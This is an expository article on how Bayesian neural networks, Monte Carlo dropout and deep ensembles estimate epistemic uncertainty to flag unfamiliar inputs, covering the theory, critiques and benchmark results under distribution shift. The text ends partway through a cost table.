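# Deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and Bayesian neural networks as warnings of unfamiliar inputs

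## What epistemic uncertainty is and how it is measured

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each class in a fixed list, such as the ten digits. Training adjusts the network's many internal numbers, called weights, until it gives high probability to the right classes on a set of labelled examples. The probabilities are a rough guide to how often the network is right on new inputs that resemble those examples, but it may give a wrong class a probability close to 1 when an input does not resemble them. Bayesian neural networks, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles are three families of methods meant to expose such cases. All three run many networks that fit the training data about equally well and treat differences between their outputs as a warning.

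Such a warning is useful because the system can then abstain or hand the case to a person, and engineers can collect more data of the kind that caused the trouble. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gives the example of a diagnostic model that classifies hard cases with high confidence when it should flag them for a doctor, and treats this as an AI safety concern. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) describes the same kind of hand-over for a post office that sorts letters by zip code and for the control system of a nuclear power plant.

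### Why one network is overconfident far from its data

The problem starts in the last step of an ordinary classifier, where a formula called the softmax turns the network's raw score f for each class into a probability. Class k gets exp(fₖ) / Σᵣ exp(fᵣ). The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, and the ratio of two classes' probabilities grows exponentially with the gap between their scores. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives the leading class a probability of 0.88, and a gap of 10 gives it 0.99995.

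Far from the training data, nothing limits the gaps between class scores. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many convex regions, and inside each region its scores are linear functions of the input plus a constant. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, a straight line away from the origin eventually enters one and never leaves it. Each score then changes at a constant rate along the line, so the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit and the top softmax probability approaches 1. This holds in almost every direction, provided that no two classes have exactly the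 same slopes within a region. Temperature scaling, a common repair for overconfidence that divides all the scores by a constant, does not prevent this because the gap still grows without limit after the division.

Hein and colleagues pointed out that the theorem does not strictly cover images, because pixel values have a fixed range, which limits how far apart two images can be. But the failure also occurs with images. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the probability it gave to its predicted digit averaged 91%.

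Gal and Ghahramani traced the problem to the use of a single fitted function. They sketched a two-class task whose training data lie in a narrow band. One curve fits the data in the band, keeps rising outside it, and yields a probability of 1 at a distant point. Many other curves would fit the data about as well but diverge outside the band. If half of them are very high at the distant point and half are very low, the average of their probabilities there is 0.5, which reflects the uncertainty much better than 1 does.

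### Altered inputs and unknown classes

Distributional shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. Its two forms have very different consequences.

Covariate shift changes the appearance of inputs whose classes the network has learned. For example, a photograph is blurred, a sensor adds noise, or a scan comes from another hospital's machine. The correct class is still among those the network can predict, so it may still classify the input correctly. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, wrote that confidence should ideally fall as the shift gets worse and accuracy drops.

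In semantic shift, inputs come from classes that are not on the list. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat-or-dog classifier shown an airplane. Both available answers are wrong, so the only useful output is a warning. Any input unlike the training data can be called out-of-distribution (OOD), but the term often refers to semantic shift in particular. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent, which seems right because a photograph can show an unknown object and also be blurred.

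### Averaging over plausible networks

Bayesian statistics gives the phrase "plausible networks" an exact meaning. Let w stand for a complete setting of the weights and D for the training data. The starting point is a prior, p(w), a distribution that expresses which settings seem reasonable before any data arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each setting by the probability which that setting gives to the training labels, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The outcome is the posterior, p(w | D), in which settings that explain the data well count for more. A Bayesian neural network keeps this whole distribution in place of one fixed setting. (A "Bayesian network", in the sense of a graph of variables, is something else.)

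To predict the label y of an input x, the Bayesian recipe averages the predictions of all settings, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

This is model averaging. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network of useful size, so in practice one takes M settings w₁, …, w_M and averages their predicted probabilities:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/M) Σₘ p(y | x, wₘ)

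All three families use this average but obtain the M settings differently. Approximations to a Bayesian neural network draw them from an estimate of the posterior. Monte Carlo dropout creates them by switching off random units in one trained network, and a deep ensemble trains each one separately from a different random start.

### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

An averaged prediction of 50/50 can arise in two ways. The image may be ambiguous, like a scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7. Uncertainty from noise or ambiguity in the data is called aleatoric, and it remains even if the right model is known. Alternatively, the training data may leave open which network is right. This uncertainty is called epistemic, and it usually shrinks with more data because the posterior narrows.

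*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either, depending on the class of models and the features they use. For example, if an X-ray fits two diseases equally well, a model given only X-rays cannot resolve the ambiguity, but adding a blood test to the inputs may resolve it.

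The usual way to measure the two parts uses entropy, which for a set of class probabilities is H = −Σ p log₂ p. It is 0 bits when one class has probability 1, and 1 bit when two classes have probability 0.5 each. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, set out the split for Bayesian neural networks:

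total uncertainty = average member entropy + disagreement

The total is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The average member entropy is what remains uncertain once the weights are fixed, so it stands for the aleatoric part. Disagreement is the difference, and it stands for the epistemic part. With two networks and two classes the arithmetic is short:

| Network A | Network B | Average | Total (bits) | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
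|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 99/1 | 1/99 | 50/50 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 70/30 | 30/70 | 50/50 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 99/1 | 99/1 | 99/1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

When both networks give 50/50, the total uncertainty is at its maximum and all of it counts as aleatoric. When they give 99/1 and 1/99, the average is still 50/50, so the total is the same, but nearly all of it now comes from disagreement between the networks. The row with 70/30 and 30/70 shows a weakness that critics have raised. The networks favour opposite classes, but the measure of disagreement stays low because neither gives a strong prediction. Partly for this reason the measure is disputed, and *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) asks in its subtitle whether these quantities are appropriate.

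The last row matters most for safety. Suppose the input is an airplane and both networks assign "dog" a probability of 99%. Total uncertainty is about 0.08 bits and disagreement is 0, so no warning appears. The formula measures only how much the sampled networks differ, not whether the input resembles the training data. It can therefore warn of unfamiliar inputs only if networks that agree on familiar inputs disagree on unfamiliar ones.

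Disagreement is also the mutual information between an input's label and the model's weights, which measures how much learning the label is expected to narrow the posterior. Inputs with high disagreement are therefore the most worth labelling. Depeweg and colleagues tested this on three toy problems in which a model repeatedly picked new points to learn from. In one problem, the noise varied from place to place and the training data clustered in three areas. Disagreement was high in the gaps between these areas, but total uncertainty was not distinctively high there. After 150 rounds, choosing points by disagreement gave a better test log-likelihood than choosing by total uncertainty on that problem (−1.79 against −1.92) and on a simulated control task (1.18 against 0.57). The results were about the same on the third problem, where the two quantities behaved alike.

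When the output is a number instead of a class, variance can replace entropy. The aleatoric part is the average of the variances that the networks predict, and the epistemic part is the variance of the means they predict.

### How researchers score uncertainty

Researchers cannot observe the true uncertainty of a prediction, so they score it indirectly. In most of these measures, "confidence" means the probability the model assigns to its top-ranked class.

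Expected calibration error (ECE) compares a model's confidence with its accuracy. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. If a network assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 images and gets 70 right, the gap in that bin is 0.20. The result depends on how the bins are drawn. A worse flaw, which Ovadia and colleagues noted, is that a model can score perfectly by ignoring the input and always returning the overall class frequencies. A model can therefore be well calibrated on average even if its confidence doesn't help identify individual mistakes.

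The Brier score and the log-likelihood are harder to game. Both are proper scoring rules, so a model gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct class, 0 for the rest), averaged over the classes. Log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class; papers often report its negative, so that lower is better. The two scores differ mostly in how heavily they penalize extreme errors. In a two-class problem, a model that gives the correct class a probability of 0.01 has a Brier score of 0.98 and a negative log-likelihood of 4.6. If that probability falls to 0.0001, the Brier score rises only to about 1, while the negative log-likelihood doubles to 9.2. A few extreme errors can therefore dominate a comparison based on log-likelihood.

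These measures all need a correct label from the network's own list, and an airplane has none in a cat-or-dog classifier. For unknown classes, researchers usually report AUROC, which can be computed for any warning score, such as entropy, disagreement or low confidence. AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It measures only ranking, so it can be high even when the network is far too confident on unfamiliar inputs. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's noise experiment, the network's average confidence on noise was 91%, but the AUROC of confidence as a detector was still 0.90 because real digits tended to get even higher confidence.

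AUROC also does not depend on how rare unfamiliar inputs are. If one input in a thousand is unfamiliar and the threshold flags 5% of the familiar ones, a detector that flags every unfamiliar input will still raise about fifty false alarms for each correct one.

Accuracy on confident predictions is the measure closest to how a warning would work in practice. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set a confidence threshold, discarded every prediction below it and measured accuracy on the rest. In practice, a person or a simpler system would handle the discarded cases. Their test mixed handwritten digits with images of letters. A digit classifier is wrong about every letter, so confident mistakes on letters lowered accuracy even at high thresholds. The share of inputs that pass the threshold also matters,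 because a model can look very accurate by discarding almost all of its predictions.

### Accuracy under shift is a different achievement from detection

A network can classify blurred photographs correctly without detecting that they are blurred. Li and colleagues argue that the two goals, classifying shifted images correctly and detecting the shift, conflict. Designers build networks to give the same output when an object moves across the frame or the picture changes in some other harmless way, and a prediction that stays the same cannot signal a change. Li and colleagues tested one version of this conflict with outlier exposure, which trains a network to give uncertain predictions on a set of unrelated images. It improved the detection of unknown classes on most benchmarks but reduced accuracy on altered images of known classes by over 10%.

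The features a network learns for separating its own classes may be useless for recognising unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs were so similar to those for cats that a detector based on distance from the training features reached an AUROC of only 0.537. A network can also be justifiably uncertain about familiar inputs, such as photographs that contain several labelled objects. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty to distinguish ImageNet photographs of this kind from images of unknown classes, the AUROC was only around 0.6.

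*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that a system should flag an input altered so severely that the task no longer has a sensible answer. It disputes the conclusion of some researchers that a model should generalise to every altered input and that detectors should look only for new classes. Satellite images under heavy cloud are an example of such severe alteration. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, most of them pretrained, each with a small classifier on top. At the highest cloud severity, mean accuracy fell to 0.15, but confidence stayed so high that abstaining below a confidence threshold rejected almost no predictions.

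## Monte Carlo dropout and other approximations to a Bayesian neural network

The posterior of a neural network cannot be computed exactly because Bayes' rule divides by p(D), the probability of the training labels averaged over every possible setting of the weights. Even if each weight could take only two values, a network with 1,000 weights would have about 10³⁰¹ settings. Some models have a formula that avoids this calculation, for example when the output is a weighted sum of the inputs and both the prior and the noise are Gaussian, but the nonlinear units of a neural network rule out such a formula. Practical methods therefore replace the posterior with a simpler distribution, q(w), from which a computer can easily draw weights.

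### Variational inference

Variational inference turns the choice of q into a training problem. One picks a family of simple distributions and adjusts its parameters until q is as close as possible to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q ‖ p), which is the average of log(q/p) over draws from q. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The posterior is unknown, but Bayes' rule splits the divergence into more manageable parts:

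KL(q ‖ posterior) = E_q[−log p(D | w)] + KL(q ‖ prior) + log p(D)

Here E_q means the average over draws from q. The term log p(D) contains the impossible calculation, but it is the same for every q, so it doesn't affect which q is best. That leaves two terms to minimise, the expected loss on the training data and the divergence of q from the prior. Minimising the loss moves q towards weights that fit the labels, and minimising the divergence keeps q from shrinking onto a single best setting of the weights.

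The direction of the divergence also affects warnings. Gal (2016) explained in *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* that the objective penalises q more for putting probability where the posterior has none than for missing regions where the posterior has some. The fitted q therefore tends to be too narrow, which makes predictions overconfident. Gal judged that this did not seem to be a serious problem in practice.

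### Dropout training as variational inference

Dropout began as a way to stop networks from memorising their training examples. For each example, every unit stays on with probability p (the keep-probability) and otherwise outputs zero. Engineers often combine dropout with weight decay, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. After training, they normally leave all units on and multiply the weights by p to compensate.

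Gal and Ghahramani interpret this ordinary procedure as variational inference with a particular q. Switching off a unit has the same effect as setting one column of the next weight matrix to zero. Dropout therefore replaces the learned matrix A with a random matrix W = A·diag(z), where each entry of z is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and q is the distribution of W. Training adjusts A and leaves p fixed.

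Both terms of the variational objective then correspond to parts of ordinary dropout training. The first term is the expected loss, an average over all on-off patterns. Dropout training already uses one random pattern per example, which gives an unbiased estimate of this average. The second term is the divergence of q from the prior, which is a Gaussian with variance 1/l² on each weight. The length-scale l expresses how smooth the function should be, and a larger l favours smaller weights. This divergence is approximately (p l²/2)‖A‖² plus a constant, where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A, so minimising it amounts to weight decay.

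Gal and Ghahramani described the model underlying Monte Carlo dropout as a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. A deep Gaussian process chains several of these, feeding the output of each into the next. For small regression problems, researchers can calculate the uncertainty of an ordinary Gaussian process from a formula, so they often use it as a benchmark for approximate methods.

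### The recipe

To obtain an uncertainty estimate, one leaves dropout on after training and runs the same input through the network T times, with a new random pattern each time. If fₜ(x) is the output of pass t, then

prediction = (1/T) Σₜ fₜ(x)

uncertainty = variance of the T outputs + 1/τ, with τ = p l² / (2Nλ)

Here N is the number of training examples, λ is the weight decay, p and l are the keep-probability and length-scale defined above, and τ is the precision of the labels, so 1/τ is the variance of their noise. This noise variance is the same for every input, so only the variance across the passes can warn of an unfamiliar one. For classification, one computes entropy or disagreement from the passes instead.

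Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate. Monte Carlo dropout needs no retraining if the network already used dropout, though the extra passes add to the computation for each prediction.

The raw variance has no fixed scale, so Gal suggested comparing it with the values on a validation set. A standard deviation of 5 is a strong warning if nearly all validation inputs give values between 0.2 and 2, but it indicates fair confidence if most give values between 10 and 15.

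### The original experiments

Gal and Ghahramani first compared Monte Carlo dropout on ten regression datasets with a variational method from 2011 and with probabilistic backpropagation, a 2015 method that also approximates the posterior over the weights. Dropout had the best test log-likelihood on all ten. On Boston housing prices it scored −2.46, against −2.57 for probabilistic backpropagation and −2.90 for the variational method. Across the datasets, its lead over probabilistic backpropagation ranged from 0.015 to 0.12.

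These results are limited evidence about warnings of unfamiliar inputs. With dropout switched off, the same network scored −2.59 on Boston housing, almost the same as probabilistic backpropagation, so most of the score did not depend on the random passes. The test examples were also random samples from the same datasets as the training examples, so the comparison did not involve such inputs.

In one of two smaller demonstrations, networks learned from about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii and extrapolated beyond them. No model continued the seasonal cycle correctly. Far from the data, the network with ordinary dropout predicted a senseless value with high confidence. Monte Carlo dropout also gave a senseless value there, but with a large spread. The spread kept growing with distance in a network of ReLU units but stayed bounded in one with TanH units,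 whose outputs level off for large inputs. The strength of the warning therefore depended on the type of unit, which engineers usually choose for other reasons.

The other demonstration used a classifier of handwritten digits and twelve images of a 1, each rotated further than the one before. The network labelled the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. Across 100 passes on the images in the middle, the scores for different classes overlapped and the softmax probabilities varied widely. The spread should be large on such images, but this evidence comes from a single digit.

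### A one-weight example

A network with one weight shows where the spread comes from. (The example is an illustration, not an experiment.) Let the output be w·x, where w equals the learned value m with probability p and 0 otherwise. The variance of the output is then

p(1 − p) m² x²

With m = 2 and p = 0.9, the variance is 0.36 at x = 1 and 36 at x = 10. The spread grows with distance from zero, much as in the carbon dioxide test with ReLU units. But the formula doesn't include how much data the model has seen or where those data lie. If all the training inputs were near x = 10, an unfamiliar input near x = 0 would still get a tiny variance.

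The exact posterior can be computed for this model, so one can compare it with the dropout approximation. Suppose the prior and noise variances are both 1 and every observation is y = 2 at x = 1. Gal derived the best m for dropout in linear models of this kind, and the table uses that result with p = 0.9.

| Observations | Learned m | Dropout variance at x = 1 | Exact posterior variance at x = 1 |
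|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.80 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 99 | 1.98 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| 999 | 2.00 | 0.36 | 0.001 |

The exact posterior variance falls towards zero as evidence accumulates, while the dropout variance rises slightly. Both variances are small near x = 0 because every line w·x passes through the origin.

### Whether the spread shrinks with more data

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) turned this weakness into a general objection. Dropout training minimises the average loss per example plus a penalty on the weights. Duplicating the whole dataset does not change the average, so the same weights remain optimal and the spread stays the same, whether the data appear once or a thousand times. The paper calls this lemma "somewhat contrived", and it does assume that the dropout rate and the penalty stay fixed. In the Bayesian derivation,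 λ should fall as N grows. But a weaker penalty lets the weights grow, which does not reduce the spread, as the table shows.

The problem matters most for an agent that explores at random while it is uncertain and should stop exploring once it has learned enough. Gal and Ghahramani tested such an agent in a simple simulated world. Its reward passed 1 within 25 batches of training, compared with 175 for a standard exploration method, but it stopped improving after about 1,000 batches because it was still making random moves.

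Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accepted that a fixed rate is a "degeneracy" because the network can then reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which it also needs for fitting the data. They learned the rate instead. When p can vary, the divergence from the prior includes a term that favours p = 0.5, where the on-off switches are most random. The objective divides this term by N, so the term matters less as the amount of data grows, and the loss pushes p towards 1. Because ordinary training cannot adjust a switch that is either on or off, they replaced it with a continuous value that is usually close to 0 or 1.

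They tested this on noisy points along a straight line. As the dataset grew from 10 to 10,000 points, epistemic uncertainty fell, and the learned share of dropped units fell from nearly 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4. Gal had already proved that, in the linear case, the best p tends to 1 as the amount of data grows without limit.

Learning the dropout rate answers the objection in principle, but isn't guaranteed to do so for any particular dataset. Osband and colleagues noted that there is no bound on how fast the approximation improves or how far it remains from the exact posterior. Optimising the variational objective can also lead to a bad rate. In one of Gal's tests, dropping half the units gave a better value of the objective than dropping none, but the network without dropout had the better test log-likelihood.

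An alternative is to search for good settings by trial and error. Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification*, tuned the dropout rate and other settings together with a loss that included predictive entropy. On a toy dataset of noisy circles, the calibration error fell from 7.2% to 3.4% at the lowest noise level. The test inputs resembled the training data, so the gain may not carry over to unfamiliar inputs.

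### Whether dropout is Bayesian

A more basic objection is that dropout does not approximate the intended posterior. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) tested dropout on a ten-weight regression problem whose posterior has an exact formula. Dropout switches each weight on or off, which allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 weight settings. None matched the weights that generated the data, so dropout gave the true model zero probability. Gaussian approximations gave it a positive probability density.

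Giving the exact true weights zero probability is less serious than it sounds, because any finite collection of networks, including a deep ensemble, almost certainly leaves them out and may still predict well. A more serious problem is that all 1,024 settings are copies of a single learned list of ten weights with some entries replaced by zero. Their spread therefore depends more on the design of dropout than on the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data. Le Folgoc and colleagues concluded that dropout changes the model, in effect adding a prior belief that many weights are zero and then drawing the switches from that prior without updating them on the data.

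In the appendix to their paper, Gal and Ghahramani had already conceded that the divergence from a Gaussian prior becomes infinite for exact on-off switches. They kept it finite by adding Gaussian noise so small that a computer would round it to zero. Gal also studied a prior that gives each weight some chance of being exactly zero, and found that the best approximation under it closely resembles dropout, which makes the form of q look less arbitrary. But the data still have no effect on the switches' probabilities unless training adjusts them, so this defence also depends on learned dropout rates.

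A poor approximation to the posterior can still rank inputs usefully. Gal used a digit classifier to select which images a person should label next. The classifier reached 5% error after 90 rounds with random selection, 53 rounds with selection by the entropy of an ordinary softmax, and 35 rounds with selection by entropy averaged over dropout passes. The pool contained only digits, though, so the result concerns hard examples of known classes rather than unfamiliar inputs.

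### Gaps in the training data

The objection that bears most directly on unfamiliar inputs concerns the places where uncertainty rises. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that a dropout network with one hidden layer of ReLU units cannot be much more uncertain between two clusters of data than at the clusters themselves. (The proof assumes that dropout does not remove inputs.) The variance of its output is

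Σᵢ Var(vᵢ) · ReLU(aᵢ(x))² + a constant

where aᵢ(x) is the signal entering hidden unit i and vᵢ is the random weight on that unit's output. Along any straight line, each term is zero on one side of a point and rises as a square on the other. A sum of such curves can form a valley but never a hill, so the variance between two points cannot exceed the larger of the variances at the two ends.

The exact posterior does not have this limit. Foong and colleagues trained networks with 50 hidden units on two separate clusters of points. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally intensive method that samples from the true posterior if it runs long enough, gave much higher uncertainty between the clusters than near them. Dropout was as confident between the clusters as at the data. The proof holds for every value of p, so learning the dropout rate cannot remove the limit.

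Depth removes the limit in theory. Foong and colleagues proved that with two hidden layers, some dropout distribution can match any continuous pattern of means and variances as closely as desired. But in their experiments with deeper networks, variational training could still produce distributions with similar faults.

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, found the same fault in networks with two hidden layers. They fitted curves to 15, 50 or 150 points with a gap in the middle. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network became less certain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while the spread of dropout's predictions stayed nearly constant everywhere. When they combined dropout networks trained from different random starts, uncertainty rose where data was missing, but this loses dropout's advantage of needing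 only one network.

The flat spread beyond the data seems to contradict the carbon dioxide test, where uncertainty grew. Network size may explain part of the difference, since Gal and Ghahramani used up to five layers of 1,024 units and Djupskås and colleagues used two layers of 32. Gal had advised using oversized networks because they can fit the data in more ways and so tend to be less certain far from it. Djupskås and colleagues also kept the dropout rate at 0.15 and did not test learned rates. Even so, the method's warnings depend so much on the architecture that they need to be checked on each new task.

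### Mean-field inference and the Laplace approximation

Mean-field variational inference uses a more conventional q, with an independent Gaussian for each weight. Training learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every weight, which doubles the number of parameters. Each training step draws w = μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise, and adjusts μ and σ to reduce the variational objective. The spread of each weight can therefore adapt to the data, unlike the switch probabilities in fixed-rate dropout.

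The drawback of this simplicity is that q cannot represent dependence between weights. Suppose the data fix the sum of two weights but not their individual values. The posterior is then a long diagonal ridge, because one weight can rise if the other falls. A product of independent Gaussians cannot stretch along a diagonal, and the variational objective penalizes placing probability off the ridge, so the fit covers only a short stretch of it.

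Mean-field inference is also overconfident in gaps between training data. Foong and colleagues proved that, in networks with one hidden layer, its variance at points on certain lines between two inputs cannot exceed the sum of the variances at those inputs. In their test with two clusters of data, both mean-field inference and dropout failed to produce the rise in uncertainty between the clusters. A q that includes correlations between weights could do better, but storing all of them for P weights takes about P² numbers. Le Folgoc and colleagues proposed a compromise that stores only a few directions in which the weights vary together.

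The Laplace approximation starts from a network trained in the ordinary way. It treats the trained weights as the peak of the posterior and fits a Gaussian around them, using the curvature of the loss (including the penalty from the prior). The Gaussian is narrow in directions where the loss rises sharply and wide where the loss is nearly flat. It covers only the region around one solution and leaves out quite different networks that fit the data equally well. For a network with P weights, the full curvature matrix has P² entries, so large networks need shortcuts. The one that needs the least computation keeps only the diagonal, which makes the weights independent again and brings back the limit that Foong and colleagues proved for mean-field inference.

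### Adding uncertainty to a large trained model

For a large model, one can leave every weight alone and estimate uncertainty from the model's internal features. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, did this for SmolVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They stored the features of its training observations and attached a Gaussian process, which scores a new observation by

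u = 1 − kᵀ(K + rI)⁻¹k

Here k lists the similarity of the new observation to each stored one, K holds the similarities among the stored ones, I is the identity matrix and r is a small constant. Similarity runs from 1 for identical features to 0 for very distant ones. With one stored observation and r = 0.01, u is about 0.01 for an exact match, 0.75 at a similarity of 0.5, and 1 far away. The score measures how well the training data cover an input and does not use the robot's actions, so it avoids the problem of networks that agree on a wrong answer.

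Keller and colleagues compared this with disagreement between two separately trained policies (the models that control the robot) on ten simulated household tasks. The correlation between a task's uncertainty and its failure rate was 0.77 for the version that takes the image and instruction features as input, and 0.75 for disagreement. When they used each score to choose which new demonstrations to request, the robot's final success rate was 65.7% with the first score and 61.9% with disagreement, compared with 54.7% for random requests. Each method had only three training runs, so the gap between the two scores is not firm evidence that either is better. The difference in computing time is clearer, at about 1 extra minute per round of requests for the first score and 44 for disagreement.

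Much of this success came from recognising which tasks the training data covered. Simply counting the demonstrations for each task gave a correlation of 0.82. Within a single task, no score was much better than chance at choosing which starting situations to hand to a stronger policy. The scores became more useful when Keller and colleagues altered the images or instructions and the stronger policy had trained on such alterations.

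The method also depends on features that were not trained for this purpose. When the robot's reported hand position was wrong by 3 cm, the version that uses the image and instruction features had an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance. Some other alterations, such as mild image noise, changed the features but did not lower the robot's success rate, so a robot that asked for help at each of them would often ask needlessly.

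## Deep ensembles, their record under shift and their cost

Dropout and the Laplace approximation build their plausible networks around a single trained one. A deep ensemble trains each network from scratch, which requires several full training runs but means its members can learn quite different functions that fit the same data.

### The recipe

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommended an ensemble of five networks with the same architecture. Each network starts from different random weights and is trained on all the data in a different random order. The loss must be a proper scoring rule, and the usual classification loss, negative log-likelihood, is one. The ensemble's prediction is the equally weighted average of the networks' probabilities.

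Ensembles of decision trees often give each tree a different random sample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that doing this with neural networks made them worse. Drawing N examples with replacement from a set of N gives each network only about 63% of the distinct examples, and random initial weights and shuffled training data already make the networks different enough.

An optional extra is adversarial training, which adds slightly altered copies of the training examples:

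x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

The change moves each input feature by ε, set to 1% of that feature's range, in the direction that raises the loss. Training on the altered copies encourages similar predictions for nearby inputs. This improved results on handwritten digits, but on photographs of house numbers the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew.

For regression, each network m outputs a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ². The ensemble treats these as a mixture of Gaussians:

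mean = average of μₘ

variance = average of (σₘ² + μₘ²) − mean²

Suppose two networks predict means of 1 and 3, each with a variance of 0.25. The ensemble's mean is 2 and its variance is (1.25 + 9.25)/2 − 4 = 1.25. The networks' noise estimates contribute 0.25, and the gap between their means contributes the remaining 1.

### The original results

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reused the ten regression datasets from the original dropout experiments. The ensemble had a better log-likelihood than dropout on eight of them, but dropout had the smaller root-mean-square error on eight. The ensemble's networks also learned a separate noise variance for each input, whereas dropout used one value for all inputs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having several networks. The results table also repeats error bars for dropout that Gal and Ghahramani later corrected, so overlapping error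 bars in it are a poor guide to which methods tied. On Boston housing, for example, the table gives dropout's error as 2.97 ± 0.85, against 3.01 ± 0.18 for probabilistic backpropagation.

The test that mixed digits with letters is closer to the problem of unfamiliar inputs. As Lakshminarayanan and colleagues added networks, the entropy of the ensemble's predictions on letters rose much faster than dropout's with the same number of passes. Dropout still classified some letters as particular digits with near-certainty. The ensemble had a weakness too, because its members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

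On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the share of wrong top predictions fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five, but only to 18.7% with ten. The test photographs resembled the training data, so this result is not evidence that ensembles give better warnings of unfamiliar inputs.

### A larger test under shift

Ovadia and colleagues ran the comparison that established ensembles' reputation. They tested an ordinary network, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field variational inference, ensembles of ten networks, and versions of dropout and variational inference that randomise only the last layer. The data included handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), ImageNet, newsgroup posts, online advertisements and bacterial DNA.

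The two photograph test sets were each corrupted in 16 ways, such as blur and fog, at five strengths, giving 80 versions of each set. The table shows the median and upper quartile of calibration error across these versions. Three quarters of the versions had an error at or below the upper quartile, so that figure reflects performance under fairly severe shift.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
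|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | no result | no result |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

The ensemble's advantage is largest when the shift is severe. At the median on CIFAR-10, dropout was slightly ahead, and temperature scaling was not far behind. At the upper quartile, the ensemble's error was well below every other method's. Calibration still got worse for every method as the corruption increased. Randomising only the last layer gave little or no protection. On CIFAR-10, last-layer dropout had an upper-quartile error of 0.292, about the same as a single network.

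Ovadia and colleagues report no ImageNet result for variational inference because they found it hard to get working on large datasets. Even for CIFAR-10, they could make only some layers Bayesian and had to remove a standard component of the network.

The ranking did not hold everywhere. On rotated and displaced digits, variational inference had the best Brier score, although it was the least accurate method on ordinary digits. The advertising test replaced categorical features with random values to simulate categories that appear and disappear over time. The ensemble had the best Brier score at most levels of randomization, but dropout overtook it when more than 60% of the values were random. The ensemble's median calibration error of 0.100 was no better than the single network's 0.097.

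The DNA test gave the most discouraging results for detecting unknown classes. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture of those and 60 unknown classes. The ensemble did best, but even the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence were correct less than 65% of the time.

### What each method costs

Let m be the computation or storage that one network needs, and k the number of networks, passes or weight samples. Ovadia and colleagues gave these costs:

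| Method | Computation per input | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | m | m |
| Dropout | km | m |
| Variational inference | km | 2m |
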